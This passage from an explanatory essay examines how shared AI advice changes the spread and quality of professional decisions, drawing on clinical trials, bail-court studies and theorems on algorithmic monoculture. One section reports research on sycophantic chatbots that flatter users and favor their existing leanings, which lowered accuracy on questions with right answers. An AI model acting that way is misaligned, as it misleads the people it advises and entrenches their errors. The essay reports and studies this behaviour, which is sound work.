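The formula for typicality bias may explain why models give uniform advice on strategy but inconsistent answers in these hospital cases. With γ = 2, an opinion that 80 percent of the training text supports rises to 94 percent of a model's answers, but one with 55 percent support rises only to 60 percent. Models would then be nearly unanimous where the training text has a clear favorite, as with rivers and distinctive products, and inconsistent where it is divided, as with a hemoglobin level just below the threshold. No one has tested this explanation directly.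 If it is right, AI advice threatens a respectable minority more than it threatens evenly matched schools of thought, because an approach with 20 percent support would shrink to 6 percent of the answers, while an even split would stay even.

AI recommendations also depend on what practitioners type. Landon and colleagues kept their cases to a few sentences, as a busy doctor might, and note that models given such brief descriptions often do not ask for more. Two doctors whose patients have different wishes, or whose wards differ in what they can safely monitor, may leave those differences out of their summaries and so receive the same default recommendation.

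## What happens to the spread of decisions when practitioners get AI advice

A model's default answer can narrow a profession's practice only if practitioners ask for it and act on it. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026, as Conlon and Schwardmann note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), and several competitors had hundreds of millions. These totals don't separate professionals from other users, so an employer's records give a better idea of how advice enters professional work.

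Penda Health runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are non-physicians licensed to diagnose and prescribe. Their medical records software has a button that requests AI advice about the current patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians requested advice in 46.8 percent of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. In July the share ranged from 29 to 54 percent across clinics. By September it exceeded 60 percent at seven clinics and had reached 81 percent at one of them.

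All the advice in this network came from one model, GPT-4o, using one of four standard instructions. But physicians who reviewed 1,469 of the consultations found that the advice led to no changes in the clinician's notes in 62 percent of them, minor changes in 24 percent, and major changes in 13 percent, though 94 percent of the answers contained new diagnostic ideas.

### Two models of spread

Suppose each practitioner's decision is a number, such as a dose. Before any advice, the decisions have standard deviation *s*, and the advice is a distance *d* from their mean.

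In one model, everyone moves a share *w* of the way toward the advice. The distance between any two practitioners then shrinks in the same proportion, so the standard deviation becomes

(1 − *w*)*s*

If every practitioner moves 30 percent of the way toward the same AI advice, a standard deviation of 10 in their decisions falls to 7. The spread shrinks whatever the advice is, even if it is absurd.

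The other model is closer to what happened in Nairobi. A fraction *q* of practitioners adopts the advice outright and the rest ignore it. The variance, which was *s*², becomes

(1 − *q*)*s*² + *q*(1 − *q*)*d*²

The first term comes from the variation among people who ignored the advice, and the second from the gap between them and the people who adopted it. If 30 percent adopt advice that lies two standard deviations from the old mean, the terms are 0.70*s*² and 0.84*s*², which add up to 1.54*s*². The variance has therefore risen by 54 percent.

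The table gives the new variance as a multiple of the old one.

| Share adopting the advice | Advice at the old mean | Advice one standard deviation away | Advice two standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Advice near the existing average always reduces variance, while advice far from it raises variance at first and then lowers it as more practitioners adopt it. In the last column, variance peaks when 37.5 percent of practitioners have adopted the advice, returns to its original level at 75 percent and falls to zero at 100 percent. A study done soon after a tool is introduced could therefore find more varied practice in a profession that is becoming uniform.

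Real practitioners fall between the two models, because some move a long way toward the advice and others hardly at all. If how far people move has nothing to do with where they started, the new variance is

(average of (1 − *w*)²) × *s*² + (variance of *w*) × *d*²

and both models are special cases. The first term always shrinks as people move toward the advice. The second is zero when everyone relies on the advice equally, and grows when reliance differs. Shared advice thus removes one source of variation, practitioners' different starting points, and adds another, their different willingness to listen.

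### One chest pain case

Choices among distinct options follow a similar pattern. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt strangely tired and short of breath after a walk. When asked what to do next, 62 percent chose an urgent stress test within two to three days, and 26 percent chose a daily baby aspirin and another visit in a week. Only 12 percent chose the answer the researchers counted as correct, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department.

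The physicians then read GPT-4's recommendation to refer the patient to the emergency department and could change their answers. Their average score across four questions about the case rose by 18 percentage points, and many of the gains came on this question. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, about a year after generating that recommendation, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead.

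That change could have reversed the effect on the physicians. Suppose that 30 percent of a large group with the same initial split adopt whatever the AI recommends, and that these adopters come evenly from all three camps.

| | Chance that two physicians agree | Share choosing the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 47% | 12% |
| AI recommends the emergency department | 37% | 38% |
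| AI recommends the stress test | 58% | 8% |

Good advice at first makes these physicians disagree more, because it moves some of them from a common mistake to a correct answer that few had chosen. Agreement would return to its starting level only once about 57 percent of them followed the advice. Bad advice increases agreement from the start, because it moves more physicians to the mistake that most already make. A hospital that judged its AI tool by how much it reduced practice variation would therefore prefer the bad advice.

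### Doses in intensive care

An early experiment on doses found effects in both directions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases. In some they saw only the patient's details, and in others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose from an AI system, or the AI's dose with a simple explanation. The system, AI Clinician, had learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients and is not a language model.

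The AI's suggestions shifted the average fluid dose for a patient by 90 milliliters an hour, or 85 when they came with an explanation. Doses varied more among doctors who saw a suggestion than among unadvised doctors when the suggested dose was above the unadvised average, and less when it was below. Suggestions from other doctors had the same effect, so it doesn't depend on the advice coming from a machine.

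Neither model of spread predicts that direction should matter, since the formulas include only the distance *d*. Direction probably matters because doses cannot fall below zero. If doctors give 100 milliliters an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 60, the lowest possible suggestion is 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, while a suggestion of 300 would be 3.3 above it. Therefore, only high advice can split doctors into widely separated groups. Nagendran and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they describe the change in variability without giving its size. They concluded that such systems might have a mixed effect on practice variation in real use.

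### Recommended, suggested and discouraged treatments

Average doses can also hide how doctors used the advice. A doctor who gives half the suggested increase might be compromising with the advice or might have rethought the case. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, designed an experiment that could show more of how doctors use advice. They wrote six deliberately difficult cases based on real patients' records. One patient was a woman with heart rhythm problems, fluid in her lungs and falling blood pressure. Another was a man with advanced cancer who wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home to his family.

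For each case, 228 American critical-care physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments on a grid, with amounts of fluid along one side and use of vasopressors along the other. A panel of five experienced specialists had already rated every treatment from 1 to 7. Between one and four treatments shared the top rating in each case, and the researchers called these optimal. Each physician saw AI advice in all cases but one, in one of three formats:

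- a single recommended treatment
- two or three options to consider
- one to three options to avoid

Without advice, physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, and 47 percent of their decisions were optimal. Always following the AI's recommended treatment would have produced optimal decisions only 32 percent of the time, yet physicians who saw that recommendation made optimal decisions 56 percent of the time. This was significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid (43 percent), but the advantage over unaided physicians could be due to chance.

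Physicians did so much better than the advice because many of them adapted it. The share choosing a treatment one step away from the recommendation on the grid rose from 26 to 39 percent when the recommendation was poor and fell from 49 to 21 percent when it was good. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes could not. Among physicians who received poor recommendations, those who chose a neighboring treatment were far more likely to reach an optimal decision than those who went elsewhere on the grid.

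One patient was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation for her became 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if she did not respond to fluid. The AI could not have recommended this, because its list of treatments contained no conditional plans. Neither model of spread allows for a physician who moves toward the AI's advice by choosing a plan the AI could not recommend.

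Sivaraman and colleagues report the number of different treatments only for unaided physicians, but their other figures suggest that decisions clustered around the AI's advice. With advice, the recommended treatment's share of decisions rose from 8 to 27 percent, and the combined share of that treatment and its neighbors on the grid rose from 41 to 60 percent.

Exact agreement may not have increased. If physicians had either adopted the recommendation or ignored it, a rise from 8 to 27 percent would mean that about 20 percent of them adopted it. Two physicians picked at random would then match more often than before only if they had matched less than about 18 percent of the time. Physicians split evenly over 7.7 treatments would match 13 percent of the time, and an uneven split would give a higher figure, so agreement could have risen or fallen. This calculation treats the six cases as one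 and leaves out physicians who adapted the recommendation, which would spread their choices further.

The other two formats affected different kinds of variation. When the AI listed options to consider, physicians chose the listed treatments more often, and the share of those treatments rose from 16 to 39 percent. It rose from 30 to 57 percent when the list was good and from 2 to 18 percent when the list was poor, though the difference between those two increases could be due to chance. With poor lists, more physicians chose treatments that the profession had almost unanimously rejected, so the added variation was mostly error.

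The AI's warnings against treatments had little effect when physicians already avoided those treatments. But in three of the six cases, the AI warned against a treatment that the specialists rated highly, and the share of physicians choosing the treatments it warned against fell from 16 to 4 percent. This is the clearest example in these experiments of advice steering physicians away from an approach that informed peers would accept.

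### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Sivaraman and colleagues gave all physicians in a group the same advice on the same patient, but a chatbot can adjust to what the user already thinks. Developers and researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users and favors their existing views. If a chatbot tells each user that she is right, advice from a single model might increase the differences between users' decisions.

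Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 American adults, who were not selected as professionals. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more supportive. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

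The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still brought people's decisions closer together. Without a chat, the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, moving both sides about equally. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would widen.

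Narrowing the gap between the two camps by a fifth reduces the overall spread by much less if the scatter within each camp stays the same. If half the participants lean each way, the gap accounts for about a quarter of the total variance, because (1.03 ÷ 2)² is 0.26. Narrowing it to 0.81 reduces that part to 0.16, so total variance falls by 10 percent and the standard deviation by about 5 percent. The result is also consistent with both models of spread, because the gap would shrink by a fifth whether everyone moved a fifth of the way toward a common answer or a fifth of each camp adopted it outright.

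The more supportive chatbot raised the share of favorable considerations to 77 percent, and the gap stayed almost as wide as it was without a chat. Sycophancy, usually considered a defect in AI models, therefore preserves differences between people. It also preserves their mistakes, since this chatbot gave the right answer less often on questions that had one.

Answers converged about as much on questions with a right answer as on questions of taste or values. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate, so some of the lost variation must have been error. On a question with no correct answer, such as how much to share with a stranger, people who changed their minds may have learned something about their own preferences or may have drifted toward the chatbot's answers. Participants became more confident that they had chosen well on both kinds of question,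 but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because they would feel more confident in either case.

Professionals might respond differently, because they know their subject and must consider colleagues and liability. They also use these tools often, and participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users learn to discount flattery and pay attention to the information in the advice.

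### How AI help can make errors less alike

Practitioners can share a blind spot even without AI. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied medical trainees who were new to reading scans. In the larger of two experiments, 336 trainees took a short course and then judged whether the growths in 30 chest scans were cancerous. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to get AI help during the course, during the task, during both or not at all. The AI was right about 25 of the 30 scans.

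To measure how alike the errors were, He and colleagues counted, for each mistake a trainee made, how many others in the same group of 84 had made it too. The average was 47 without AI and fell to 26 with AI help during the task.

Part of that fall is automatic, because people who make fewer mistakes also share fewer. If errors were unrelated, the number of other trainees who shared a given mistake would, on average, be the group's error rate times 83, the number of other trainees. Dividing the actual count by this expected count gives a rough measure of how similar the trainees' errors are, adjusted for accuracy.

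| AI help | Accuracy | Others making the same mistake | Expected if errors were unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 1.8 |
| During the course only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 1.7 |
| During the task only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| During both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 1.4 |

AI help during the task made errors less alike even after this adjustment, most likely because trainees without AI were misled by the same scans. The AI corrected many of these shared mistakes and did not replace them all with its own, because the trainees did not always follow its advice. Trainees who had help only during the task disagreed with the AI in 23 percent of the cases where it was right and in 67 percent of those where it was wrong.

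Help during the course had a different effect, making trainees more accurate but leaving their remaining errors about as alike as before. By another measure, which compares the majority votes of three trainees with what three independent judges would achieve, errors became slightly more correlated. These trainees had all learned from the same ten examples with the same AI annotations, whereas those helped during the task compared the AI's answers with their own first impressions, which differed from person to person.

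In a second experiment, trainees had AI help for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On the last 15, they were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for trainees who had never had help. They also had fewer mistakes in common, so the AI's effect on the spread of decisions continued after the help ended.

These results come from novices who had a lot to learn, could win a prize for top performance, and were advised by an AI that was better than they were. Experienced radiologists would have fewer shared misconceptions for an AI to correct. The radiologists' AI also gave them a probability and measurements rather than a persuasive paragraph, and they could still look at the scan themselves.

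### When uniformity is the aim

Other researchers use AI in training to make doctors' decisions more alike. Wu and Li (2026), in *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training*, followed 100 junior eye doctors at a hospital in Zhengzhou, China, through a 12-week course on diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Half had conventional teaching, and the other half practiced on simulated patients while an AI system scored their decisions against the national guideline and the consensus of three senior specialists.

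The main outcome was each doctor's agreement with a reference plan, measured by kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa started at about 0.4 in both groups and rose to 0.52 in the conventional group and 0.93 in the AI group. On five key decisions, such as how to stage the disease and which treatment to start with, the AI group matched the reference about 96 percent of the time and the conventional group 59 percent.

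These figures compare doctors with the reference plan, not with each other. But two doctors who each match the same plan 96 percent of the time must agree with each other at least 92 percent of the time. Wu and Li call this convergence "homogenization" and treat it as the purpose of the course. The doctors took the tests without the AI, and the gains were still there a month later.

The improvement is large enough to raise some doubt about the study's design. Doctors were assigned to groups by when they had enrolled in the program, not at random. The AI's feedback and the reference plan also both drew partly on the same national guideline, so the AI group had spent 12 weeks practicing something very similar to the test.

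Whether the convergence is good depends on which decisions converged. Staging a damaged retina is much like reading an X-ray, and a patient may lose her sight if a young doctor gets it wrong. The choice of first treatment, though, can depend on what the patient will tolerate and how often she can come back. Wu and Li also scored how well the doctors adapted treatment to individual patients, and the AI group again did much better (90 out of 100, compared with 65). This is some evidence that these doctors had not just learned a single recipe. But agreement with guidelines was one of the score's five criteria, and the main test gave at most half credit for departing from the reference plan, however good the reason.

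### In working hospitals and courts

Experiments with written cases may exaggerate the influence of advice, since participants have nothing else to rely on. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this influence in ordinary practice at two hospitals in western China. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot, PreA, before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist as usual. The chatbot took a history and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and their consultations with these patients were 29 percent shorter than those with patients who had not used the chatbot.

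Tao and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used PreA. It did little better than guessing. They also compared history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately and found no significant differences. They conclude that specialists were not copying the AI's opinions into their notes.

This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the test could miss a moderate convergence. Suppose specialists divide evenly between two treatments without the chatbot and 60 to 40 with it. Someone guessing a patient's group from the treatment alone would be right 55 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. The same specialists also saw patients from both groups, so if the reports changed their general habits, the notes on both groups would have changed together and the comparison would not show it. The AI's reports also rarely contradicted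 the specialists' notes openly (in fewer than 6 percent of cases), although many notes were too incomplete to compare.

Spiro's test on public forecasts found no detectable shift toward the models' opinions, but it also relied on data from ordinary use and could have missed a modest effect.

Courts had algorithmic advice long before hospitals had chatbots. In many American jurisdictions, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score that estimates the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, but may overrule it. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider such scores in 2011. Bail decisions changed markedly at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits.

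Judges given the same algorithmic score can still differ in when they overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) examined whether such overrides improved bail decisions. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Discretion therefore preserved variation in this court system, most of it error but some of it skill that would have been lost if judges had always followed the score.

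### Separating lost error from lost legitimate variation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang could judge the overrides against defendants' later conduct, and the study by He and colleagues had verified diagnoses. The reviewers in Nairobi had only their own judgment, but they applied it to both the AI's answers and the clinicians' notes. They considered 115 of the AI's answers harmful, and clinicians adopted 67 of these at least in part. When the clinician's own notes posed a risk to the patient, the advice led to a full or partial correction only about a fifth of the time. Clinicians left 62 percent of the notes unchanged, but this independence did not protect them very well against bad advice.

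A standard with a single right answer can't reveal a loss of legitimate variation. Researchers need one that accepts several options, and they need to measure spread among the acceptable options separately. Entropy makes this possible, since it divides exactly into parts. If *P* is the share of decisions that are acceptable, then

total entropy = *H*(*P*) + *P* × (entropy among acceptable choices) + (1 − *P*) × (entropy among the rest)

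where *H*(*P*) is the entropy of the division into acceptable and unacceptable decisions.

Suppose that specialists would accept treatments A and B for a patient but not C or D, and that physicians without advice split evenly among all four.

| | A | B | C | D | Acceptable | Total entropy (bits) | Entropy among acceptable choices (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
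| Advice against C and D | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Advice in favor of A | 80% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Both kinds of advice raise the share of acceptable decisions from 50 to 80 percent, so they would look equally good in a trial that reported only that share. But the second kind also eliminates B, while the first leaves the choice between A and B as open as it was.

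Of these studies, only the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues has what this calculation requires: random assignment of advice, a rating for every treatment, and cases in which several treatments share the top rating. The physicians' responses are public, so other researchers could do the calculation. However, the five specialists needed a discussion to settle 28 of the 88 ratings, which suggests that the line between a mistake and a minority view was not always clear to them either.

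Even that experiment can't show whether advice makes treatment less suited to the individual patient, because every physician who saw a given case saw the same patient. To test this, researchers could use pairs of patients who differ in one relevant respect, such as how much risk they will accept for a chance of going home. If physicians treat the two patients differently without advice but alike with it, the advice has removed a difference that served the patients, even if every treatment was acceptable.

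## What shared advice does to the quality of many decisions together

A tool that improves each practitioner's decisions can still make the profession's decisions worse as a whole. When the result of each decision doesn't depend on the others, improving each one improves the whole. But when several people pool their opinions on the same case, or compete for the same few options, the outcome depends on whether they make the same mistakes as well as on how many they make.

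### How many opinions a group really has

Hospitals hold case conferences and appeal courts sit in panels partly because individual errors tend to cancel out. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate a quantity, such as the right dose of a drug, and their errors are equally large and average zero. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has 1/*n* of the error variance of a single estimate. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the group is only as good as a smaller number of independent advisers:

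effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three advisers whose errors correlate at 0.2 count as 2.14 independent opinions. At 0.77, the average correlation Spiro found among three AI models' forecasts, they count as only 1.18. Spiro's way of measuring error inflates the correlation, so the models probably differed more than 1.18 suggests. Adding more advisers at that correlation would help little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.77 would count as fewer than 1.3 independent opinions.

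Shared advice can create such a correlation among practitioners who had none. Suppose doctors' own errors are independent with variance 1, and each doctor moves a share *w* of the way toward the same AI estimate. The AI is exactly as accurate as a doctor, and its error is unrelated to theirs. The average of *n* doctors' estimates then has error variance

(1 − *w*)²/*n* + *w*²

| Share of the way toward the AI | One doctor | Average of two | Average of five |
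|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The advice helps a doctor working alone in every row. When doctors move 70 percent of the way toward the advice, a pair does slightly worse than an unaided pair, and a panel of five has two and a half times the error variance of an unaided panel. Moderate reliance helps the pair, but moving even halfway toward the advice makes the panel of five less accurate than it would be unaided. A more accurate AI would raise the level of reliance at which a panel starts to do worse than an unaided one, but that level would still exist for a large enough panel.

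The top row makes unaided panels look better than they are, because people share errors too. In the experiment by He and colleagues, trainees without AI tended to misread the same scans, and AI help during the task made trainees' errors less alike. An AI that doesn't share a profession's common errors can improve the judgment of a panel as well as that of its individual members.

### Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem

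When decision-makers compete, sharing an algorithm can cause harm even if nobody pools opinions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even though it is more accurate than the judgment it replaces. Critics of algorithmic monoculture had often compared it to planting a single crop, which yields well until a new disease arrives, but this harm can occur without any such shock.

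In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list, whereas two human evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

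Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. With a factor of 0.5 for the human evaluators, a ranking with one pair in the wrong order is half as likely as the correct ranking, and a complete reversal, which has all three pairs in the wrong order, is one eighth as likely. A smaller factor means a more accurate ranking. The algorithm's factor is 0.46, so it puts the best candidate first 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.1 percent for the humans.

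The table gives a firm's average payoff, counting the chance of hiring first and the chance of hiring second equally.

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. Both therefore adopt it and average 1.236 each, but they would have averaged 1.241 if both had kept their human evaluators.

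The firm that hires first gains from the change, with the average value of its hire rising from 1.429 to 1.472. The firm that hires second loses more, falling from 1.054 to 1.000, because it must take the second name on the shared list after its rival hires the first. Neither firm hires the best candidate if that list ranks her last, whereas with two human evaluators, one may rate her fairly even if the other underrates her. She goes unhired 12.7 percent of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6 percent when both use humans.

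Kleinberg and Raghavan's general theorem needs two conditions. One, a preference for the first position, holds if the top name on a ranking is better on average than the second name in cases where an independent, equally accurate ranking puts someone else first. A firm that hires second then does better with an independent ranking than with its rival's, if both are equally accurate. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, holds if the firm that hires second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking and so left better candidates available.

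The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the humans. If the rival uses it, a firm prefers its own human evaluator, because of the preference for the first position. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. Payoffs change smoothly with accuracy, so at some accuracy in between the firm is indifferent:

payoff(algorithm against algorithm) = payoff(human against algorithm)

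By the preference for weaker competition, a human-using firm does worse against an algorithm than against another human:

payoff(human against algorithm) < payoff(human against human)

Together these lines show that two firms using the algorithm do worse than two firms using humans. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but two firms using it still do worse than two using humans. If the rival uses a human, the more accurate algorithm is always the better choice. So for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though together they would do better with humans.

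The range of such algorithms can be narrow. In the example, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its human evaluator if the algorithm puts the best candidate first less than about 59.3 percent of the time. Above about 60.5 percent, both firms gain from sharing it. The firms adopt it and end up worse off only when its rate falls between those two figures.

### How large the loss can be

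The loss in this example is about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated a loss of about 4 percent in another case, with bell-curve errors and three candidates of random quality. With three firms and four candidates, they found average payoffs of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing makes no difference in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of rankings, because the second name on a used list is exactly as good as the top remaining name on a fresh one. Under some patterns of error, sharing a rival's ranking is an advantage.

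The gap between independent and shared evaluation grows when many firms compete. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which each applicant needs only one firm to score her above its hiring cutoff. When firms evaluate independently, her chance of a job depends on the highest of her many scores. If very large errors are rare, the highest score exceeds true ability by about the same amount for everyone, so the market hires almost exactly the best applicants even though each firm judges poorly. When firms share an algorithm, they all use the same score for each applicant, so adding firms does not correct the algorithm's errors.

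This result depends heavily on the kind of error. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that if huge errors are common enough, the highest of many scores mostly reflects luck, and independent firms hire almost at random.

Applicants' interests differ from firms'. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job under a shared algorithm gets their first choice of firm, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all of them. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one whether firms share an algorithm or use their own, but the shared algorithm more often leaves out people whom well-informed firms would have hired.

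Correlation can also help people on average while widening the gaps between groups. In *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (2022, revised 2025), Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski studied colleges whose assessments agree more closely for some groups of students than for others. When assessments of one group become more correlated, more students in every group get their first choice, but more students in that group get no place at all. Suppose there are two groups of students, and two colleges each make offers to the top 30 percent of each group. If the colleges judge one group independently, 49 percent of its members (0.7 × 0.7) receive no offer. If the colleges always agree on the other group's scores, 70 percent of its members receive none. Each college makes offers to the same share of both groups, so an auditor who examined one college at a time would not find the disparity.

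A later theorem limits the overall loss. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Robert Kleinberg (not Jon, who worked with Raghavan), Sinanaj and Tardos proved that when each firm chooses its adviser in its own interest, the candidates the firms hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible assignment of advisers to firms. The result holds for any number of firms and advisers.

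To see why, consider the people the firms would hire under the best assignment. If other firms have already hired at least half of these people, measured by value, when their intended firms choose, then the actual hires include at least half of the best possible value. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when the intended firms choose. Each firm could then switch to the adviser it would have under the best assignment, and the values the firms would get from switching separately would add up to at least half of the best possible value. Since no firm wants to switch, their current hires must already be worth at least that much in total.

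The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every adviser is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If advisers share a systematic bias that breaks the second assumption badly enough, the loss has no limit. The theorem also assumes that firms choose freely among advisers, but a hospital department may not if its managers require a particular product. A guarantee of half is also not very reassuring when the decisions concern patients, though typical losses should be much smaller.

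Raghavan helped prove the original theorem, but he and Hedden now consider monoculture less harmful than its critics do. They note that Kleinberg and Raghavan, like Peng and Garg, compared a shared algorithm with fully independent judges, but real judges share many errors, which reduces the advantage of diversity. In their own simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's separate assessment of each candidate did better than the independent firms, which did better than an ordinary shared algorithm.

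A language model trained on a whole profession's writing pools what practitioners wrote in general, not their separate assessments of the client at hand. It therefore isn't such an average, though it might look like one. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that anyone could easily collect all those assessments.

Kim and colleagues tested some of these predictions by having language models rank real résumés in simulated job markets. Among the markets that used AI, firms hired the weakest applicants, as rated by humans, when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the strongest when each firm used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but the recent models were accurate enough to make up for the lost diversity.

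### Practitioners who do not compete

All of these models assume that once one firm chooses an option, other firms can't. But a doctor who prescribes a drug leaves it available for the next doctor's patient, and a teacher who adopts a reading method doesn't stop a colleague from using it. When options aren't used up, the average quality of separate decisions depends only on how accurate each one is.

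Suppose 100 doctors each see one patient with the same condition and would choose the better treatment 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, about 80 patients get the better treatment, give or take 4. Now suppose all 100 follow a model with an 85 percent chance of being right about this condition. The expected number rises to 85, but the actual number will be either 100 or 0. A patient who cares only about her own chances should prefer the shared model. A health system might not, if it could cope with 20 patients getting the worse treatment but not with 100. But a shared mistake can be easier to find, and correcting the model corrects it for all the doctors.

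*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the theorem to law without this qualification, arguing that a more accurate algorithm could improve one legal decision-maker's work yet reduce the overall quality of decisions once courts everywhere use it. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion for ordinary rulings, because a judge who grants bail to one defendant leaves the next judge's options unchanged. The concern is sounder where courts check each other's work. Appeals are meant to catch the first court's errors, and they would catch fewer if both courts relied on the same model.

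Some professional decisions affect who gets something scarce. Transplant teams compete for donor organs, and teachers' references help decide who gets a university place. Business advice comes closest to the theorem's assumptions, because consultants often serve rival companies. Romasanta and colleagues found that leading models consistently favored competing on distinctive products over competing on low prices. If the companies in a market follow that advice, they crowd into the same strategy and leave price-conscious customers to any rival that ignores it.

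Models may not correct for such crowding on their own. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which people varied their choices when the payoffs rewarded difference, while language models kept choosing alike. The paper's simulation of a freight market suggests that a market can correct for the crowding. The AI agents started out in extreme agreement, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' actions. Medicine and teaching have fewer such signals, since no price rises when too many doctors choose the same treatment.

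### People whom everyone turns away

Shared advice can make practitioners more accurate on average and still leave clients who consult several of them worse off. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 30 percent of the patients who have it, and undiagnosed patients see up to three doctors. If the doctors' errors are independent, all three miss it in 2.7 percent of these patients. Suppose instead that every doctor follows a model that misses the disease in only 20 percent of patients, but always the same ones. More patients are diagnosed at the first visit, but 20 percent never get the diagnosis, about seven times as many as when the errors were independent.

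In practice, the contrast would be smaller, because doctors' errors overlap and doctors sometimes overrule the model. Similarly, if a child fails to learn to read with one teacher's method, next year's teacher may try another, unless both teachers follow the same model's default.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization, meaning that particular people or groups receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it as

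share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

A value of 1 means failures overlap no more than expected by chance. In the disease example, the doctors who share a model score 25, since 20 percent is 25 times the 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) expected by chance. The measure divides by the expected share so that an accurate system doesn't look harmless just because it fails few people.

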